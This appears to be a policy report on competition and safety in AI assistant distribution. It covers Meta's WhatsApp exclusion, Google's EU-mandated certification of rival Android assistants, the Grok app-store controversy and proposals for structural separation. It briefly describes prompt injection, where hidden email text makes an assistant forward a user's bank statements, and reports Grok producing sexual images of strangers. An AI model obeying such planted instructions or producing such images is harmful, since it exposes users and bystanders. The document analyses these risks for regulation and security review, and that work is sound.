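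After the June order, Meta complained that some of the world's largest companies would now use a paid product for free. It called this "regulatory over-reach subsidised by the many European companies that pay", according to The Irish Times' *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI agents* (2026). The order did benefit companies that can afford to pay, such as OpenAI. But replies to customers had been free for all businesses since November 2024, and European companies were paying for other messages, such as advertisements. Meta's complaint became stronger on 1 October 2026, when it began charging ordinary businesses for replies while AI assistants' replies stayed free under the order.

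The Commission published its full reasoning on 20 October. It had rejected Meta's claims that access was unnecessary, that technical pressure justified the ban and that the fee gave rivals meaningful access, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. None of these arguments concerned the safety of the excluded chatbots.

Meta's earlier openness hurt its legal position. A dominant company that has never let rivals use something can usually refuse them unless they need it to compete. Steptoe's *Must Meta Open WhatsApp To Competing AI Assistants?* explains that withdrawing access is easier to condemn, especially when the company built the service for outsiders to use. The Commission's guidelines of September 2026 take the same approach, according to Mayer Brown's *What's Happening In Digital Markets Competition Regulation?* (2026). As an unwelcome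 result, platform owners could keep new features closed from the start so that nobody can later accuse them of taking access away.

Meta appealed to the EU's General Court in August 2026, according to its lawyers, Slaughter and May. The Commission's case for acting urgently builds on its earlier order against the chipmaker Broadcom. Steptoe notes that in that decision the Commission considered that interim measures can also address gradual harm.

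Meta still bans rival assistants from WhatsApp outside the countries where regulators stepped in. Its *New pricing policy for AI Providers leveraging the WhatsApp Business Platform* (2026), updated on 15 October 2026, permits them only where the law requires it. That meant 32 countries: the 30 in the European Economic Area, Brazil, where Meta still charges, and Türkiye, where it does not. Meta has evidently handled the extra traffic in those countries, although opening WhatsApp worldwide would add more.

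### Developers that compete with their customers

A model developer can also use these methods against companies that build applications on its models, and its contracts often give it the right to do so. In 2025 Anthropic's commercial terms barred customers from using Claude to build a competing product or train a competing model. OpenAI's terms barred customers from using its models' output to develop competing models. Such clauses protect a developer from customers who would copy its model. They can also apply to a customer that has changed nothing, because its existing coding tool becomes a competing product when the developer launches its own.

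Anthropic was already selling its own coding tool, Claude Code, when it restricted Windsurf's access to its models in June 2025. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said Anthropic gave less than five days' notice before cutting off nearly all of Windsurf's direct access to several Claude models. Anthropic said it objected to supplying OpenAI, which was expected to buy Windsurf. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, added that the company was short of computing power and wanted to keep it for customers that would stay.

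Later events support that explanation. OpenAI's deal collapsed in July, and another coding start-up, Cognition, bought Windsurf and announced that users had access to Claude again. Windsurf competed with Claude Code before, during and after the restriction, but the restriction began when OpenAI was expected to buy Windsurf and ended after the deal collapsed. In terms of Besanson's model, Anthropic also had few fees to lose, because OpenAI would probably have moved Windsurf to its own models anyway.

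Windsurf could turn to other suppliers, including Google and OpenAI, which makes its case less serious than exclusion from WhatsApp. EU rules on refusing access apply only to dominant companies, and under the Commission's new guidelines, a company with less than 40% of a market is unlikely to be dominant. Anthropic had about 32% of business use of AI models through APIs in early 2026, according to an industry estimate that Besanson cites. Regulators could reach a different conclusion about dominance if they defined the market more narrowly. Besanson quotes a figure of 54% for Claude Code's share of AI programming tools, while Brookings put it at roughly a quarter.

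Developers can also keep their most capable model for selected customers. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about a dozen partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws, and released the less capable Claude Opus 4.7 to everyone. Besanson shows that withholding a model becomes more profitable as its lead over the public version grows and as the developer excludes more customers. Restricting access may still benefit society if a general release would do enough harm.

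Anthropic had a safety reason and possibly a commercial one for limiting access to Mythos, so the restriction alone does not show which one motivated it. But Anthropic published its reason for the restriction, included its competitors Google and Microsoft among the partners, and promised a broader release once safeguards were ready. A developer trying mainly to hold back competitors would be unlikely to give its best model to two of the strongest.

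### The case against intervening

Barnett would regard many of these worries as premature. *"Minority Report"* defends partnerships between platforms and developers as efficient and mostly non-exclusive. Few young companies can pay on their own to train a leading model, and platforms invest in them because they expect to sell computing power or better products in return. Rules that made such investments less profitable could reduce the number of independent developers, which regulators want to increase.

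Microsoft's behaviour fits this argument well. It owned a large stake in OpenAI and controlled Windows and the most widely used office software, so it could have offered only OpenAI's models. But it added Claude to its Copilot products from September 2025 and invested up to $5 billion in Anthropic. Despite Microsoft's reach, Copilot's share of paying AI users fell from 18.8% in July 2025 to 11.5% in January 2026.

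Critics of early regulation also argue that AI markets change too quickly for rules to keep up. Anthropic's share of business use was about 12% in 2023 and had almost tripled by early 2026. Kirkwood cites a study in which EU investigations of this kind lasted almost four years on average, so a regulator could easily finish a case against a company that was no longer important in the market. The International Center for Law and Economics, a US research group that is usually sceptical of antitrust intervention, has made a related argument about data. Google and Meta had far more user data than OpenAI, yet OpenAI launched the first hugely popular chatbot.

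Regulators may also mistake a useful product for an abuse. Many people probably like having an assistant inside the messaging app they already use, and a company has less reason to build one if competitors will get the same position free. Besanson favours regulation but concludes that perfectly equal treatment would not be best, because it would discourage owners from investing in their systems.

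These are good reasons to leave most partnerships alone. They apply less well to WhatsApp, where Meta owns both the platform and the assistant, and a rejected developer has no equally popular messaging app to turn to. The rapid change is also mostly in models. Messaging is far more stable, and WhatsApp's lead lets Meta offer its assistant to the same users whether or not it has the best model that year. Ribera drew the opposite conclusion from the speed of AI markets, arguing that rivals could be gone before an ordinary investigation ended.

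There is still little evidence of actual harm. The Commission found a risk to competition, which is easier to establish than lost innovation or higher prices. Because Meta allows rivals on WhatsApp in some countries but not others, researchers could compare how quickly small assistants grow in the two groups of countries. Large differences would undermine the claim that WhatsApp is just one of many ways to reach users.

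### What exclusion does to a more careful rival

Meta banned every general-purpose assistant except its own from WhatsApp, however well the other developers had tested theirs. Developers could not regain access by running more tests, so the ban removed any commercial reward for safety that WhatsApp might have offered. The timing could also have put cautious developers at a disadvantage, because a company that put its chatbot on WhatsApp before 15 October 2025 could stay for three more months, while one still testing on that date could not launch there.

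When a platform owner excludes a rival's model, the effect on users' safety depends on which models they switch between. Suppose the rival's chatbot gives a dangerous answer in one of every 100,000 conversations and the owner's does so in five. Moving ten million conversations from the rival's chatbot to the owner's would increase the number of dangerous answers from 100 to 500. If the rates were reversed, the move would prevent 400 dangerous answers. An owner that excludes every rival blocks the careful ones as well as the careless ones.

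Losing users also makes testing harder to afford. A thorough round of tests costs about the same however many users a model has. If it costs $10 million, that is 20 cents per user for a model with 50 million users and $1 per user for a model with 10 million. Besanson's formulas also imply that a rival's effort on its app is proportional to its market share, so a rival that loses half its share would put in half the effort. This applies to safety work only to the extent that users notice it and choose an app because of it.

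Fees and poor service can hurt careful developers most, even when every rival faces the same terms. Meta charged for each reply, so a chatbot cost its developer more if it first asked what the user meant or sent a crisis line number in a separate message. Some apps have a second model check each answer before the user sees it. If the model supplier limits the number of requests, such an app can serve only about half as many people as one that skips the check. If the supplier slows each request, the app's users wait for two slow responses instead of one.

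## Platform owners as safety reviewers of rival models

AI assistants on phones can now read the screen, open other apps and press buttons in them. Hidden text in an email could make a badly secured assistant forward the user's bank statements to a stranger, an attack called prompt injection. Somebody should therefore check an assistant before it gets this much access. Google knows Android best, but it also makes Gemini, which competes with the assistants Google would be checking.

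In July 2026 the European Commission ordered Google to open Android to rival assistants, but allowed it to require certification for the most sensitive functions. Google will therefore review its competitors' assistants for admission under terms the Commission partly wrote.

### Why somebody has to check

Asking users for permission is not enough. In response to a draft of the order, Apple (2026) cited a survey of 205 people about the permissions they gave AI agents. About 90% granted more access than they should have, and 78.2% agreed when an agent wrongly told them it needed certain data. One user's mistake can also hurt other people, because an assistant that reads messages has access to what friends and colleagues wrote. Encryption offers little protection because the assistant works with the decrypted text.

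Apple is not neutral, because the same law applies to the iPhone, but its concerns would be reasonable whoever raised them. Apple concluded that the platform owner should do the vetting. The owner controls the layer that every app runs on, and users and regulators hold it responsible when something goes wrong. If an outside body certified an assistant that then emptied someone's bank account, the developer, the certifier and Google could each blame the others.

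A platform owner also gains commercially by refusing a rival's model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that admitting a rival's assistant to Android would cost Google $1 per user in expected security problems and $5 in lost Gemini revenue. EU law bars Google from charging for access, so it would lose the full $6. Even if the rival fixed every security flaw, Google would still lose $5 per user, so no amount of safety work by the rival would make Google want to admit it. A reviewer with no assistant of its own would consider only the security problems, though it would probably know less about Android.

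Apple proposed that rival assistants send their requests to a trusted agent inside the operating system, which would decide what data to release and carry out the action. This could stop many attacks. But every request from a rival would pass through Apple's software, so Apple's conflict of interest would continue after it admitted the rival to its platform.

### The 11 features

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) sets duties for gatekeepers, companies that the EU designates as controlling an important route to users. Under Article 6(7), a gatekeeper must give other companies free access to the operating system features that its own services use. The European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) describes an order of 16 July that specifies how Google must do this on Android, which about 60% of EU users have. The order is binding, but it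 is not a finding that Google broke the law, and it carries no fine.

The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* lists 11 features that Google must open. Google may reserve five of them for assistants that meet privacy, security and integrity standards, but it may not add commercial conditions.

| Feature | What an assistant can do with it | Can Google restrict it? |
|---|---|---|
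| Long press on the home button | Open over the current screen and use what is on it | No |
| Always-on hotword | Wake up at a spoken command | No |
| Central access to app data | Search data that apps store on the phone | Yes |
| Context-aware intelligence | Use the screen or location to make suggestions unprompted | Yes |
| Ambient data | Receive live input from the microphone, camera and screen | No |
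| Structured integration | Send messages or schedule meetings through functions that apps offer | Yes |
| Screen automation | Operate apps in a separate window, as a person would | Yes |
| System integration | Change settings such as brightness or Bluetooth | Yes |
| System-level on-device models | Use models already on the phone, such as Gemini Nano | No |
| On-device model implementation | Install and run its maker's own models on the phone | No |
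| Background execution | Keep working while the user does something else | No |

Somewhat oddly, an assistant may need a certificate to turn off Bluetooth but not to receive a live feed from the microphone and camera. This may be because Android apps could already ask users for access to the microphone and camera, whereas acting inside other apps is newer and mistakes there are harder to undo.

*Keeping the Gate* (2026), a Wolters Kluwer legal commentary on the order, points out that the restricted features are almost exactly those that would most help a rival compete. They let an assistant understand what the user is doing and act on it. Without a certificate, a rival's assistant could respond when called by name but do little of what makes Gemini useful.

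### A rival applies for certification

A hypothetical small company, Alder, makes an assistant that answers messages and books trains. The assistant needs structured integration and screen automation, so Alder will need a certificate if Google restricts those features. Google must publish draft terms by 1 February 2027, and Alder and the Commission can comment on them. Google must publish the final terms and start accepting applications by 1 May. Writing these terms probably gives Google more discretion than any later step.

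Alder must first show that its product is the right kind of assistant. Wolters Kluwer quotes the order as allowing Google to require "advanced reasoning capabilities" for interpreting and acting on what users want. Google decides how advanced they must be. If Alder's assistant only booked train tickets, it might fail this condition even if it posed no danger.

The assistant must also be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", meaning the dangers of software that acts by itself. If hidden instructions fool Alder's assistant in 3 of 100 test attacks, Google could write terms that allow the assistant or exclude it, because the condition sets no maximum failure rate.

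Google can examine Alder's practices as well as its product. It may ask whether the company keeps up with newly discovered AI vulnerabilities and has policies for monitoring its assistant's resilience, and it can decide how much documentation is enough. A large competitor's security department produces such documents routinely, while a company with ten employees may do the same work and have much less paperwork to show for it.

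According to the Commission, independent third parties will certify assistants alongside Google, but Wolters Kluwer notes that Google approves those certifiers. Because they depend on that approval, they have some reason to be strict with Google's competitors, although they would lose credibility if they rejected good products.

Alder should have an answer within four weeks, or by 29 May if it applies on 1 May. That is about nine weeks before Google's deadline of 1 August 2027 for opening the features. If rejected, Alder would have time for two more reviews before then, provided it could fix the faults quickly. The four weeks start when the application arrives, so Google and Alder could still argue about whether the application was complete.

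Alder can appeal a rejection it thinks is unfair, but Google appoints the appeal body. Google can also revoke a certificate, or temporarily suspend an assistant if Google has "a consistent body of evidence" of practices that could cause immediate harm to users. Wolters Kluwer objects that the order does not define how strong this evidence must be, and that Google's existing tools for disabling harmful apps have a record of false alarms.

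Platform owners need some power to suspend rival models. If attackers found a way to make Alder's assistant send them money, waiting months for a regulator would be much worse than a mistaken suspension. But if the platform owner mistakenly suspended the assistant in the week of Alder's launch, Alder could lose users whom a successful appeal would not bring back. Requiring an outsider to confirm any suspension that lasts beyond a short limit would reduce that danger.

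Even with a certificate, Alder will have to check whether its access is as good as Gemini's. The April draft often required Google to open particular programming interfaces, which outsiders can test directly. For several features, the final order requires only equivalent functions, so checking means comparing how the two assistants perform. Wolters Kluwer's *All for one and one for none* had already found the draft vague about performance. In the earlier Apple case, the Commission had set explicit speed and capacity measures for one wireless feature, but the draft rules for Android's spoken commands had no comparable numbers.

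### The contrast with the Apple decision

In March 2025 the European Commission ordered Apple to open the iPhone to other companies' connected devices of any type, including watches and headphones (*Summary of Commission Decision of 19 March 2025*, 2025). Apple may protect the integrity of its system, but only with measures that are strictly necessary and proportionate.

Wolters Kluwer argues that the Android order contradicts the reasoning in the Commission's Apple decision. In that decision, the Commission told Apple that a gatekeeper could not choose which companies benefit from access. It also found that EU lawmakers had considered cybersecurity and data protection as grounds for restricting access, but settled on integrity alone. Apple could not turn companies away simply because it did not trust them, since trust was subjective and outsiders could not verify it. The Android order lets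 Google ask whether a developer follows security news and has suitable policies, which comes close to asking whether the developer is trustworthy.

Wolters Kluwer thinks the most likely explanation is that the Commission considers AI assistants riskier than watches and headphones. That seems right, although the Apple decision did involve some sensitive data, including saved Wi-Fi passwords. An assistant may take instructions from anyone who can email its user, while a watch mostly does what its maker programmed it to do.

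The extra risk justifies a security test, but it is not a reason to let Google choose the certifiers and the appeal body. The April draft was stricter on this point. According to Apple, it required that "neutral and independent third parties" do any vetting, that disputes be settled independently, and that Google's own products go through the same process. Apple called these conditions unworkable. The Commission could have kept them and still added the new security standards.

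### Google's objection and the case for opening Android

Google, by contrast, objected that the order gave rivals too much. In *The DMA should not undercut security & privacy for Europeans*, published on the day of the decision, Google said that AI assistants already had safe access to Android because phone makers helped to vet them. It argued that the order would give outside apps powerful permissions without that vetting.

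This claim is too sweeping for the five restricted features, where Google can set security conditions and suspend an assistant that becomes dangerous. The claim is stronger for ambient data, which Google cannot reserve for certified assistants. Even there, the Commission says Google may take strictly necessary and proportionate measures to protect the system, and EU privacy and cybersecurity law still applies. Much of Google's statement concerns a separate order, issued the same day, that requires it to share search data with competitors.

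Google has appealed against both orders to the EU's General Court, according to Hindustan Times' *Google Appeals EU Requests on Android AI Access, Search Data Sharing*. It also asked the court for a temporary suspension, but Macfarlanes' *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (2026) says this request reportedly covers only the search data order. If so, the Android deadlines continue to apply during the appeal. A win for Google on security grounds would make it easier for other gatekeepers to resist similarly detailed orders.

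*Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe* (Scott Morton, 2026), written for the Brussels think tank Bruegel, defends the draft measures. Most people carry one phone, so an assistant that works badly on it has no other good way to reach them. Scott Morton compares Gemini's reserved place on Android with Google's earlier conduct in search, where a US court found in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly. Regulators spent more than a decade on Google's search business without restoring much competition, so Scott Morton wants them to act before one company dominates AI assistants.

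Scott Morton gives three replies to the privacy objection, which Apple often raises about the iPhone. Users are asking for assistants that read their email and check their bank balance. Apple has already in effect let Google provide AI services on the iPhone. And a platform owner can set standards for any company that wants access.

The last reply is the strongest, and the final order adopts its approach. The first is weaker because people can want an assistant to check their bank balance without understanding what a hijacked assistant could do, and the survey Apple cites suggests that many people grant access carelessly. The second is also weaker because Apple's contract with one large supplier, which it has examined closely, does not show that it could safely admit hundreds of others.

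Opening access slowly also has drawbacks. The draft order would have required most of the changes by January 2027, seven months earlier than the final order. Google has until August 2028 to let several assistants listen for their own spoken commands at the same time. If Scott Morton is right that the market could soon settle on one assistant, some rivals may have given up by then. The dispute can also leave users with fewer assistants for a while. In June 2026, Apple delayed its new version of Siri in the EU and blamed the DMA.

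### Telling a safety ground from a pretext

A platform owner that gives a safety reason for excluding a rival is hard to challenge, because the reason may be true and also serve the owner's commercial interests. Meta gave no safety reason for excluding rivals from WhatsApp. When an owner does give one, a regulator can ask whether the owner would have admitted a rival as safe as its own assistant, without having to work out which motive persuaded a manager.

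The simplest way to check whether security explains Google's rejection of a rival assistant is to put Gemini through the same test. Suppose a certifier tries 1,000 attacks on each assistant, and 30 succeed against Gemini while 25 succeed against Alder's assistant. If Google then rejects Alder's assistant as too easy to attack, security is a poor explanation unless the 25 successful attacks were more serious. The Commission requires Google's conditions to be non-discriminatory, but its summary of the order does not mention a test for Gemini.

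If Alder's assistant fell for 80 attacks, a refusal would be easier to defend. But Google might still have picked attacks it had already trained Gemini to resist, so an outside certifier should choose at least some of the attacks and set the pass mark before anyone sees the results.

Apple rejects equal testing. It argues that an operating system's owner continuously audits its own deeply integrated software and is responsible for the whole device, so it should not have to treat an unknown developer the same way. That is a fair reason to ask newcomers for more documents, but not to exempt Gemini from attack tests, because a hidden instruction that makes an assistant leak someone's messages does the same damage no matter who built it.

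Publishing rejection rates would also help, but the raw figures could mislead. If Google rejected 10 of 20 general assistants but only 2 of 20 narrower tools that don't compete with Gemini, the difference might be justified, because general assistants ask for more access. The regulator should compare applicants that want similar access and had similar test results. If Google still rejected half of Gemini's competitors and none of the others, safety would be a much less plausible explanation.

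The regulator may have very few applications to study in the first year. Rejection rates also miss developers that withdraw or never apply because they expect to fail. The regulator could fill some of these gaps by looking at how long each application took, the reasons for refusal and the results of appeals. If Google usually rejected competitors for vague reasons and dropped its objections on appeal, that would look suspicious even with only ten cases.

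The final order makes this kind of checking harder for outsiders. The draft required Google to supply public versions of five types of progress report. Google must now supply a public version of only the final report on each feature, unless the Commission asks for the others. Wolters Kluwer warns that rivals will have less information on which to base a complaint, so the Commission will have to find more of the problems itself.

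A regulator should also ask whether a milder restriction would have worked. FSFE, a European free software group, accepts in *Google Android Antitrust Ruling Shows the Next Battle* (2026) that security concerns may be real, but says they do not justify control by the dominant company where less restrictive options exist. If Alder's assistant were vulnerable only when making payments, Google could require users to confirm each payment. Google would need another reason to refuse it access to calendars as well.

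Finally, the regulator could test the assistants that already have deep access to Android alongside those that Google rejects. Google says the assistants with access are safe and that phone makers help vet them. The comparison would show whether Google holds newcomers to a higher standard than its business partners.

### When admission review is too lenient

Platform owners can also be too lenient. During the Grok scandal, US senators Ron Wyden, Edward Markey and Ben Ray Luján asked Apple and Google on 9 January 2026 to remove both X and the Grok app from their stores until X dealt with the problem. Neither company removed them. This does not prove that Apple and Google did nothing, because a store can also press a developer privately by rejecting an update or threatening removal.

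Apple's and Google's written rules gave them grounds to act. Apple's review guidelines bar overtly sexual or pornographic material, and Google Play's policies specifically mention apps that claim to undress people. The companies could have replied that Grok was a general chatbot, that X was a social network with many other uses, and that the developer was already adding restrictions. An unknown developer of an app that only undressed people would have had a much weaker defence.

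Apple and Google had a commercial reason to remove Grok and a safety reason that many people would have accepted, so competition with Grok does not explain why the apps stayed. Google had Gemini to promote, and Apple was working with both Gemini and ChatGPT. On 12 January, in the middle of the scandal, Apple and Google announced that Gemini would support Apple's AI, and Apple also continued its partnership with ChatGPT. Apple is apparently paying about $1 billion a year for Gemini, according to press reports that Scott Morton cites, while Google pays Apple more than $20 billion a year in search revenue.

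Google had one financial tie that favored Grok, as a long-standing shareholder in SpaceX. But SpaceX did not acquire Grok's developer until February, and any gain to Google through those shares would have been small compared with its interest in Gemini.

Fear of a competition case is a more plausible explanation, at least for Apple. X and xAI sued Apple and OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that Apple favoured ChatGPT in its App Store. If Apple had removed Grok five months later, Musk's lawyers could have presented the removal as further evidence of favouritism. There is no proof that this influenced Apple's decision. If it did, competition law, which discourages platform owners from inventing safety problems, also made Apple slower to act on a real one. A published standard that applied equally to ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok would have made removal easier to defend.

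Apple and Google also bore little of the harm. Apple told the Commission in May 2026 that operating system owners have an incentive to keep users safe. It also complained that the draft gave Google no way to keep makers of "nudification" apps away from its on-device models. Apple's argument about incentives is fairly convincing when the victim owns the phone and may switch to another brand, but it does not cover bystanders such as the women in Grok's pictures.

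According to Wolters Kluwer, Google's certification conditions mostly concern an assistant's abilities, its resistance to attack and its developer's security practices. An assistant could meet all of them and still make sexual pictures of strangers. Apple noted that EU institutions had affirmed their intention to ban nudification apps. A clear legal ban would leave store owners less room to weigh that harm against their own business interests.

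## Structural separation: forbidding one company to own both

X reviewed Grok while both had the same owner, and Google now has to review assistants that compete with Gemini. Structural separation, a law forbidding any company to own both a large platform and a model developer, could remove both conflicts of interest. SpaceX would have to sell either X or Grok's developer, Meta would have to choose between WhatsApp and its AI models, and Google between Android and Gemini.

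Lina Khan, who later chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, made the general case for separation in *The Separation of Platforms and Commerce* (2019). She argued that a dominant platform has the means and the motive to favour its own products over those of businesses that depend on it. A rule against favouritism leaves that motive in place, so regulators must catch each instance at a company that knows far more about its platform than they do. If one company cannot own both businesses, the motive is gone, and regulators can check compliance by looking at ownership.

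Khan was writing about online shops, search results and apps. None of the six purposes Khan found behind earlier separations is safety testing, although one, preventing conflicts of interest, comes close in the case of banks.

### Banks, railroads and telephones

A bank deciding whether to make a loan judges risk, much like a platform deciding whether to carry a model. In 1956 Congress barred companies that controlled two or more banks from owning most other kinds of business, and gave them two years to sell the ones they had. One aim was to stop a bank from lending to suit its parent company's strategy. When Walmart tried to acquire a bank in the mid-2000s, critics feared the company would press the bank to ignore credit problems. Walmart withdrew its application.

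The 1956 law did not cover companies that owned only one bank. By 1970 the six largest American banks had set up one-bank holding companies to enter other businesses, and Congress then extended the ban to these companies. Regulators loosened the ban around 2000. Even so, banking is the only one of Khan's five main examples in which the separation has survived.

By 1900 six companies owned 90% of America's anthracite, a hard coal, and independent mines complained that the railroads would not give them enough wagons. Congress responded in 1906 by forbidding railroads to carry most goods that they produced or owned. Railroads got around the ban by moving their mines into separate companies. In one case that reached the Supreme Court in 1915, the railroad and the coal company shared directors and an office building, and a vice-president of the railroad was also president of the coal company.

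The Court decided that control mattered more than shares, so a railroad could own part of a truly independent coal company but could not run one as a department. In 1920 the Court also ordered the separation of a railroad and a mine controlled by the same holding company. Khan adds that the 1906 law had banned ownership but not contracts, so a railroad could get much the same result by signing an exclusive deal, and that the Court used antitrust law to close this gap. Railroads still dominated coal afterwards, partly because J.P. Morgan and other large banks controlled interests in several of the companies.

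In a 1982 settlement, AT&T agreed to give up its local telephone companies, whose lines every long-distance competitor needed. The settlement also required the separated companies to connect all long-distance carriers on equal terms. A judge supervised the arrangement for twelve years, until Congress replaced it in 1996 with a law meant to promote competition. According to Khan, that competition never came, because officials allowed companies in the industry to merge again.

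### What a rule for AI would have to define

The first problem is deciding whether the platform and the model are separate products. American courts ask whether customers want to choose the two separately, a test they applied when Microsoft argued that its web browser was part of Windows. A chatbot and a messaging service are probably separate by this test, since millions of people chose to use ChatGPT through WhatsApp, but a phone and its spam filter probably are not. If the rule covered every AI model, Google would have to remove ordinary functions from Android, so the rule would have to apply only to general-purpose models, or to assistants that users can recognise as products.

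Lawmakers would also need a size threshold. In 1971 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) required telephone companies with annual revenue above $1 million to keep data processing in a separate subsidiary. It later raised the threshold so high that only AT&T and one other company exceeded it. Khan prefers a threshold based on market share rather than revenue, because discrimination does the most damage when businesses have no other way to reach customers.

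The choice of threshold could decide whether the rule applies to X. WhatsApp and Android are hard for an AI company to avoid, but X has larger competitors, so a threshold based on dominance might exempt the platform with the worst documented safety failure. For safety, the number of people a platform reaches matters more than whether its users could go elsewhere. The EU's Digital Services Act already uses a threshold based on reach, and X is above it. However, a rule based on reach would also break up companies with little power to exclude anyone.

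Forcing existing owners to sell is far more disruptive than banning future combinations. Congress exempted timber from the railroad law because some railroads had built their tracks solely to carry it and might otherwise have gone bankrupt. A ban that applied only to new combinations would avoid this disruption, and could have stopped SpaceX from buying the coding tool Cursor. But it would let Google and Meta keep both their platforms and their AI developers while stopping a newer company, such as OpenAI, from buying a platform to compete with them.

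Minority stakes need their own rule, because a test based on control, as in the railroad cases, would probably let Amazon and Google keep their non-voting shares in Anthropic and Microsoft keep its 24% of OpenAI. India adopted a stricter rule for foreign online retailers in 2019, barring any company in which the retailer owns a stake from selling on its marketplace. A similar rule for AI would prevent Amazon and Google from selling Claude through their clouds until they had disposed of their shares. Anthropic would have a lot to lose, because it depends on cloud marketplaces for much of its revenue.

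The law would have to cover control by a person as well as by a company. Until March 2025, X and Grok's developer were separate companies, and Musk controlled both. A ban that covered only one company owning the other would not have applied to them.

A milder version lets one owner keep both businesses in separate divisions. The FCC's 1971 rule required separate accounts, officers, staff and equipment. Khan doubts that this is enough for digital platforms, because regulators struggle to check whether information is leaking between the divisions. This approach could work even less well for safety. X could not easily refuse Grok because both divisions would have the same owner, and a barrier meant to protect competitors' secrets might also keep X's safety staff from seeing xAI's test results.

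### Who has proposed it for AI

Most proposals aim to separate models from the cloud, the data centres that companies rent to train and run them. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) propose separating the cloud from the models and applications that run on it, and treating cloud companies as "utility providers of a commodity product", like electricity suppliers. They prefer separation partly because regulators could enforce it more easily than an equal-treatment rule. They would still add equal-treatment rules, since an independent cloud company could refuse a customer or charge it a prohibitive price.

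Von Thun and Hanley (2024) write in *Stopping Big Tech from Becoming Big AI*, a report supported by the Mozilla Foundation, that the largest technology companies "could be forced to divest their cloud computing businesses". They are more tentative about consumer platforms, writing that separation "could conceivably be imposed between AI foundation models and operating systems" (they use "foundation models" to mean general-purpose models). They reason that a company that owns both can reserve the best features for its own AI and lock in users.

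Vipra and Korinek treat a break-up as a last resort. Their examples include a rule that would bar investors in leading model developers from also investing in computing power or services such as search.

Separating cloud services from models would do little about the failures at X and Meta. Amazon, Google and Microsoft would have to restructure, while SpaceX could keep both X and Grok, and Meta could keep its chatbots on WhatsApp and Instagram. The main safety benefit would be at services such as Microsoft's Azure, where reviewers would no longer have an in-house model to favour. Separating models from operating systems would end Google's conflict of interest over Android, but would not affect social networks or messaging services either. A law aimed at Grok on X would have to go further than von Thun and Hanley's examples.

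All of these arguments are mainly about competition. Narechania and Sitaraman suggest that problems such as bias and poor privacy may partly result from concentrated markets, and von Thun and Hanley warn that consumers could lose products that put safety first. Neither work tests whether a separately owned platform would review models more strictly.

### Google's AI holdings in the search case

The US government came close to forcing a separation in its case over Google's search monopoly. In November 2024, after winning the case, the Justice Department and a group of states asked the court to make Google sell its Chrome browser and its investments in competing AI companies, including Anthropic. They also wanted the option to force a sale of Android if other measures failed. Google would have kept Gemini, so only the sale of Android would have separated a phone operating system from its owner's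 model.

Anthropic objected, telling the court that the sale would make it less competitive and so strengthen its much larger rivals, according to the law firm Mintz (2025). In March 2025 the government dropped the demand. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Executive Summary of Plaintiffs’ Revised Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) explains that evidence gathered for the case had revealed a risk of "unintended consequences in the evolving AI space". The government still worried that Google could use its money to influence AI companies, so it asked for advance notice of future investments instead.

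Anthropic opposed that as well, calling it a "significant disincentive" for Google to invest in smaller AI companies, Godoy reported. Anthropic had an obvious interest in staying on good terms with a wealthy investor. But the concern about funding is more credible than if it rested on Anthropic's word alone, because the government had wanted the sale and changed its mind after seeing the evidence.

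In *United States v. Google LLC*, Mehta (2025) refused in September to order the sale of Chrome or Android, because Google had not used either to impose the illegal restrictions. The judge also refused to require advance notice of investments, which had nothing to do with Google's violations, and found no legal or factual basis for a ban on self-preferencing.

Mehta did restrict how Google distributes its AI. For six years, Google may not sign exclusive contracts for the Gemini app, make access to its app store depend on installing Gemini, or stop a partner from offering a competing AI product. Google may still pay to have Gemini installed or prominently placed. Mehta left ownership alone and restricted contracts, which Congress had overlooked when it banned ownership in 1906.

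The opinion describes generative AI as highly competitive, though it also cites OpenAI's estimate that in December 2024 it had about 85% of the US market and Gemini had 7%. Such a large share is weak evidence of healthy competition, but it did suggest that Google's power in search had not yet carried over to chatbots. Tech Policy Press' *Decision in US vs. Google Gets it Wrong on Generative AI* argues that the ruling ignored Google's cloud business and that no AI competitor can offer a new model to as many customers as Google can.

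Both sides appealed. The government and most of the states challenged the remedies in February 2026 (Verdict, *US government appeals remedy in Google search antitrust case*). In May, Google asked the appeals court to throw out the whole ruling, or at least to keep companies such as OpenAI from receiving the search data it must share (MacRumors, *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine*, 2026). In July, the government asked the court to consider banning payments for default placement (Perlman, *Enforcers Defend Google Search Win, Seek Payment Ban*, 2026). Academics, advocacy groups and several of Google's rivals then argued that the "relatively modest remedies" leave Google able to dominate AI as well as search (Koenig, *Search Rival, Advocates Back DOJ Against Google In DC Circ*, 2026). The court will hear the appeals in January 2027 (Perlman, *DC Circ. Tees Up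 Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments*, 2026).

American judges seem reluctant to break up Google even after finding that it broke the law. A judge in Virginia refused to do so in a separate case about advertising technology, according to Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal*. Von Thun and Hanley note that EU competition law allows a forced sale only if no equally effective rule on conduct exists, or if such a rule would burden the company more. A general ban on owning both a platform and a model developer would therefore probably need new legislation in the US and the EU.

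### Would an independent X have refused Grok's image tool?

If such a law had made Musk sell X to an unrelated buyer before December 2025, the new owner would still have benefited from the record traffic and borne little of the harm. It might well have wanted an image tool for that reason. But it would have gained nothing from extra downloads of the Grok app, and it could have chosen a tool from a stricter developer.

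Ownership could change which supplier a platform chooses. Suppose, using invented numbers, that X expects to make 10 from Grok's tool, after fines and lost users, and 15 from a stricter tool made by another company. An independent X would pick the stricter tool. If Grok's developer also expects to make 30 from having its tool on X, a company that owned both would expect 40 from Grok's tool and 15 from the stricter one, so it would pick Grok's.

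The two companies could still reach the joint owner's result by contract. Grok's developer could pay X 10 to use its tool, which would leave each with 20. Google similarly paid Apple for its search engine's place on the iPhone. A separation law that allowed payments for placement could therefore leave users with the same tool they would have had under joint ownership.

Other contract terms could weaken X's veto. If X would lose 20 by carrying the tool, an independent X would refuse it. But if X had agreed to pay a penalty of 30 for refusing any update, it would lose less by carrying the tool.

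| Arrangement after the sale | What X could do about the image tool |
|---|---|
| X can use several developers and reject any update | Refuse it or switch to a stricter model |
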